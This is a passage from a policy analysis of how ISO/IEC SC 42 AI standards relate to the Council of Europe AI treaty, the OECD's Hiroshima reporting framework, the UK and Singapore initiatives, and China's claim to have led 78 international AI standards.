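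Under Article 16, states must adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In November 2024 the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted a method for this, called HUDERIA, which states are free to use, adapt or ignore. Assessors first analyse the context in which a system will operate to see where it could threaten rights. They consult the people it may affect, assess the impacts, draw up a plan to reduce them, and repeat the work as the system changes.

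The OECD places most of these stages in the same tables as the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001, so an organisation could reuse some of its work. HUDERIA's idea of risk is nevertheless closer to the OECD's than to that of ISO 31000. Someone assessing the interview tool would start from the applicants' right to equal treatment, whatever the employer's objectives.

A state could use SC 42's standards to carry out part of its duty. For example, it could require public employers to buy hiring tools only from suppliers certified to ISO/IEC 42001, and to obtain the supplier's impact assessment. Regulators would then have documents to inspect and a common format for comparing them. For private companies not acting on behalf of the state, the treaty gives governments more choice in how to address the risks, so standards could play a larger part.

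But the state would still be responsible if the tool kept rejecting disabled applicants. The treaty requires it to uphold equality, take account of the needs of disabled people and make effective remedies available. An auditor can check whether the supplier assessed the tool's effects, but only a court or regulator can decide whether an employer broke discrimination law and order compensation. Article 16 also requires states to assess whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or a ban. States cannot rely on ISO/IEC 42001 to decide this, because a company could carefully manage and document a system whose purpose violates human rights.

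## What companies and governments do with the standards

The G7's code leaves developers to choose their own technical standards, and the Council of Europe's treaty leaves much of the choice to states. The best public record of what companies choose is the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD runs for the G7. The first version named no ISO or IEC standards, but the second, from May 2026, gives three SC 42 standards as examples. Governments publish SC 42's standards as national ones, match them to their own frameworks and send experts to draft new ones.

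### How the reporting framework works

G7 ministers agreed in Trento in March 2024 to find a way to monitor how organisations apply the Hiroshima Code of Conduct. The OECD tested a questionnaire that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025. It had 39 questions under seven headings, from risk evaluation to the social benefits of AI. Organisations that choose to take part write their own answers, which the OECD publishes in full, and should report again every year.

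*The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a Brookings Institution study by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), counted 24 reports by late November 2025. The OECD counts 25 for the year. Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese and seven American. The group included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as a Korean preparatory school and a tiny German consultancy. None came from Britain, France or Italy, although all three belong to the G7. There were no Chinese companies either, probably because participants must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or its AI partnership, or that adheres to the OECD's AI Principles.

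The OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. It has more tick-boxes, new questions about AI agents, and guidance on which questions suit developers and which suit companies that only use AI. OECD (2026) lists more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI, but not Google or Anthropic. The OECD received 31 reports between June and September.

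### Which standards the OECD names

Three of the original 39 questions were about "international technical standards or best practices" for evaluating risks, governing AI within the organisation, and tracing the origin of content. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* gives no examples of such standards. A company could truthfully answer yes if it followed an industry best practice but no formal standard.

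The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is more specific.

| Subject of the question | Standards given as examples | Which come from SC 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying risks | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Thresholds for severe risks | ISO 31000 | None |
| Standards used to identify and assess risks | ISO/IEC 27001, 42001, 23894, 42005 | All but ISO/IEC 27001 |
| Security policies | ISO/IEC 27001 | None |
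| Disclosing software vulnerabilities | ISO/IEC 30111, 29147 | None |
| Standards used for risk management and governance | ISO/IEC 27001, 42001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Marking AI-generated content | C2PA, an industry specification | None |

The OECD names the standards only as examples, alongside alternatives such as NIST's framework and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company that uses none of them can answer "No" and still complete its report.

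Some of the examples also fit their questions poorly. The OECD cites ISO 31000 in a footnote about thresholds based on the scale and reversibility of harm, but that standard defines risk by its effect on the organisation's own objectives. ISO/IEC 42001 appears among sources for classifying risks, although it largely leaves companies to set their own risk criteria.

A bigger problem in measuring SC 42's influence is that all the ISO/IEC standards share one tick-box. If 20 of the 31 organisations ticked it, the number using SC 42's work could be anything from 0 to 20, because some may hold a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 while others may only have one for ISO/IEC 27001, the much older information security standard. The OECD also asks companies to describe the standards they use for risk management and governance, so the written answers are much better evidence than the ticks.

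### What companies report about standards

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises a longer working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in ten findings from the first 20 reports. It mentions the OECD's AI Principles and the EU AI Act as frameworks that guided how organisations classified risks. It gives no figure for the use of ISO/IEC 42001, but a ten-point summary leaves out a lot, so this does not mean that few companies used the standard. The OECD also found that organisations were increasingly helping to write standards on content provenance, which is mostly outside SC 42's field.

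Bogen and colleagues describe how different kinds of companies used standards in their reports. Some small developers wrote in the style of an audit and cited many standards and frameworks, apparently to look more mature than their size would suggest. Large business software companies also described how their practices aligned with several standards. Telecoms operators and IT services firms tended to fit AI into their existing risk management and focused less on problems specific to AI.

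A reference to a standard can therefore be partly advertising. It can still be useful, because business customers can ask the supplier about the standard it advertises. But a company that cites six standards has not necessarily done more than a company that cites one and holds a certificate for it.

The tick-boxes in version 2.0 make some practices easier to count. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a blog post of 1 December 2026, 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy AI agents, and 20 of those 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach, as well as the model. The OECD first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for reports for its next full review. It has since extended the deadline to 15 January 2027, according to its *Inside AI risk management*, so the review will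 not appear before then.

### How far to trust the reports

The OECD checks that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It does not check whether the answers are true, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations must attest that their reports are accurate, and the OECD can remove those that gave false information. A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance with the code, and the OECD warns participants that reporting does not make them compliant with any other framework.

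"We use ISO/IEC 42001" could thus mean that a company is audited every year or only that it once bought a copy of the standard. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the reports state which parts were independently audited, who audited them, when, and what they found. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit would fit this well, at least for the parts about management.

Even honest reports are hard to compare. Of the 24 that Bogen and colleagues examined, 13 covered the whole company, 10 mixed company policy with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. The shortest was 9 pages and the longest, Microsoft's, was 60. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which companies can later change. Most did not clearly separate what the organisation already did from what it planned. The reports described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores.

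The study also drew on interviews and a survey with 110 responses. Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave an affiliation. About half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. The interviews and survey provide useful feedback from people interested in AI governance, but they cannot show how common a practice is across the industry.

The reports cannot show that either, because participation is voluntary and companies with something good to report are probably more likely to take part. Even on the task force that helped the OECD design the framework, fewer than half of the 17 organisations submitted a report. If most of the reports cited ISO/IEC 42001, the proportion among all AI companies could still be low.

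Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. The objection has some merit, since a company that admits a weakness would rank below one that keeps quiet. But without comparisons, a careful company gains little from reporting. Participants have also asked for a shared glossary based on OECD definitions and international standards. ISO/IEC 22989 would be an obvious source, but the OECD would first have to address the differences between its own definition of an AI system and the standard's.

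### The UK's AI Standards Hub and BSI

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, leads the AI Standards Hub with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. The hub opened in 2022 with government support. Its searchable database, training and events help companies, regulators and civil society groups find AI standards and learn how to take part in writing them. In March 2025 it held an international summit in London with the OECD and the UN human rights office.

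BSI, one of the hub's partners, casts the UK's vote in SC 42 and publishes the British editions of international standards. The hub itself has no vote. A British charity could learn from the hub how to object to a draft, but it would have to submit the objection to BSI.

The hub's database covers standards from several organisations, so listing an SC 42 standard there does not mean that the British government recommends it. Inclusion in the OECD's database of AI policies, which covers more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations, is not a recommendation either. An OECD analyst added ISO/IEC 42001 to that database in July 2026 (OECD, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)*, 2026). The entry only makes the standard easier for officials to find.

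Countries also adopt the standards as national ones. iTeh's *Information technology*, a catalogue page, lists a Slovenian edition of ISO/IEC 42001, SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. The "EN" means the text is also a European standard, so CEN's rules should lead BSI and the other members to publish it too, as with ISO/IEC 23894.

### Crosswalks from Singapore and the United States

Singapore has done more to connect a national framework with SC 42's work. Its government agency IMDA developed AI Verify, a voluntary framework for testing AI systems that the AI Verify Foundation oversees. In June 2024 the foundation published *Crosswalk*, which matches the controls in an annex to ISO/IEC 42001 with AI Verify's numbered checks.

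Some of the matches are straightforward. The controls on information for users and other interested parties are matched with AI Verify's five transparency checks, and those on suppliers and customers are matched with accountability checks. Other matches are looser. None of the ISO controls has "fairness" in its title, and all nine fairness checks are matched with the controls for the AI life cycle, which deal with matters such as design, testing and monitoring.

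A company might use AI Verify to test whether its hiring tool gives men and women different scores. Even if the result is bad, the test can help the company show that it has a process for checking the tool, as ISO/IEC 42001 expects. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has documents that are useful for AI Verify, but it may not have run this test.

The crosswalk lists only the controls in the annex of ISO/IEC 42001 and omits the requirements in the main text, such as internal audits and management reviews. A company that has completed AI Verify therefore still has a good deal to do before it can get a certificate. The foundation also matches groups of controls with groups of checks without explaining how close each match is. The table is a helpful starting point for a compliance team, but it would give a regulator a poor basis for treating the two frameworks as interchangeable.

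In the United States, NIST has published a crosswalk that maps its voluntary AI risk management framework to ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can use it to reuse work they did for the standard when they apply the framework, and NIST can still change the framework without ISO's approval.

### China's 78 standards

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator announced that China had led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Of these, 29 are foundational standards on subjects such as data governance, security and human-computer interaction. The other 49 are for particular industries, and the regulator coordinated the work of 15 Chinese technical bodies on them.

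"Led" is a fair description of the first group. For the second, the Chinese report by 付 uses a weaker phrase, closer to "coordinated and promoted". The examples in this second group are at very different stages. A standard on AI in the running of smart cities, with experts from 16 countries, is a newly approved project, while the first part of a series on predicting when industrial equipment will need maintenance has already been published. The examples also include two published standards on smart water management, which cover general management and data and are not specific to AI.

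The officials did not say how many of the 78 belong to SC 42. Most of the industry standards probably do not, because ISO and IEC have other committees for cities, manufacturing, logistics and water. The 29 foundational standards are more likely to. If all 29 were among the 101 documents and projects that SC 42 had in September 2025, China would have led about 29% of the committee's work. The true share is probably lower, since JTC 1 has separate subcommittees for information security and user interfaces.

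SC 42 developed ISO/IEC 5259-4, published in 2024, which sets out a process for managing the quality of data used in machine learning. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a Chinese standards institute, said at the announcement that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted the standard as an important technical reference for assessing compliance in AI.

Fan did not name the bodies, and the statement needs confirmation from a European source before anyone relies on it. It could mean that European standards bodies published the text as a voluntary European standard, as they did with ISO/IEC 42001, or that an EU committee listed it as background reading while drafting something else. The strongest meaning would be that the European Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal as a harmonised standard under the AI Act, which would let companies that followed it presume they met the matching legal requirements.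 "Technical reference" sounds like one of the weaker meanings.

### Shared work or a contest for influence

The Chinese regulator presents its work as a contribution to global public goods, and this is partly right. A country that pays experts to draft standards saves others the expense, and a data-quality process is useful to a hospital in Brazil wherever the project leader came from. A Chinese project leader also cannot impose a text, because China has one vote like every other country.

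But leading a project gives a country advantages beyond its vote. The country that proposes a project chooses the problem and usually writes the first draft, which other delegations then amend. Its companies also learn early what the standard will require and can design their products to meet it. 付 describes China as moving from active participation to taking the lead, which suggests a country that cares about its position. The US government also sees a contest. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and it promised to counter authoritarian influence in standards bodies.

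The two governments' statements are better evidence of their aims than of their success, and a count of the projects each country leads measures effort. To find out whether China got its way, a researcher would have to compare its first drafts with the published standards and see what other countries changed or removed. Influence probably matters less for a management process than for a technical specification that favours one company's patents or makes a surveillance system easier to sell.

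Prestige is also a motive. Xinhua reports that China and several other countries have drafted guidance on the risks of generative AI, including deepfakes and the deliberate corruption of models, and that the regulator calls it the world's first proposal for an international standard on governing generative AI. Singapore makes a similar claim for its proposed standard on testing generative AI. Both claims could be true, since the proposals cover different subjects.

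China can also spread its standards without going through ISO. According to the November announcement, the authorities are having 78 Chinese national standards translated into 12 languages. The first 15 foreign-language editions on AI are already out. A country that adopted one of these would be using a text that no national body outside China had voted on.
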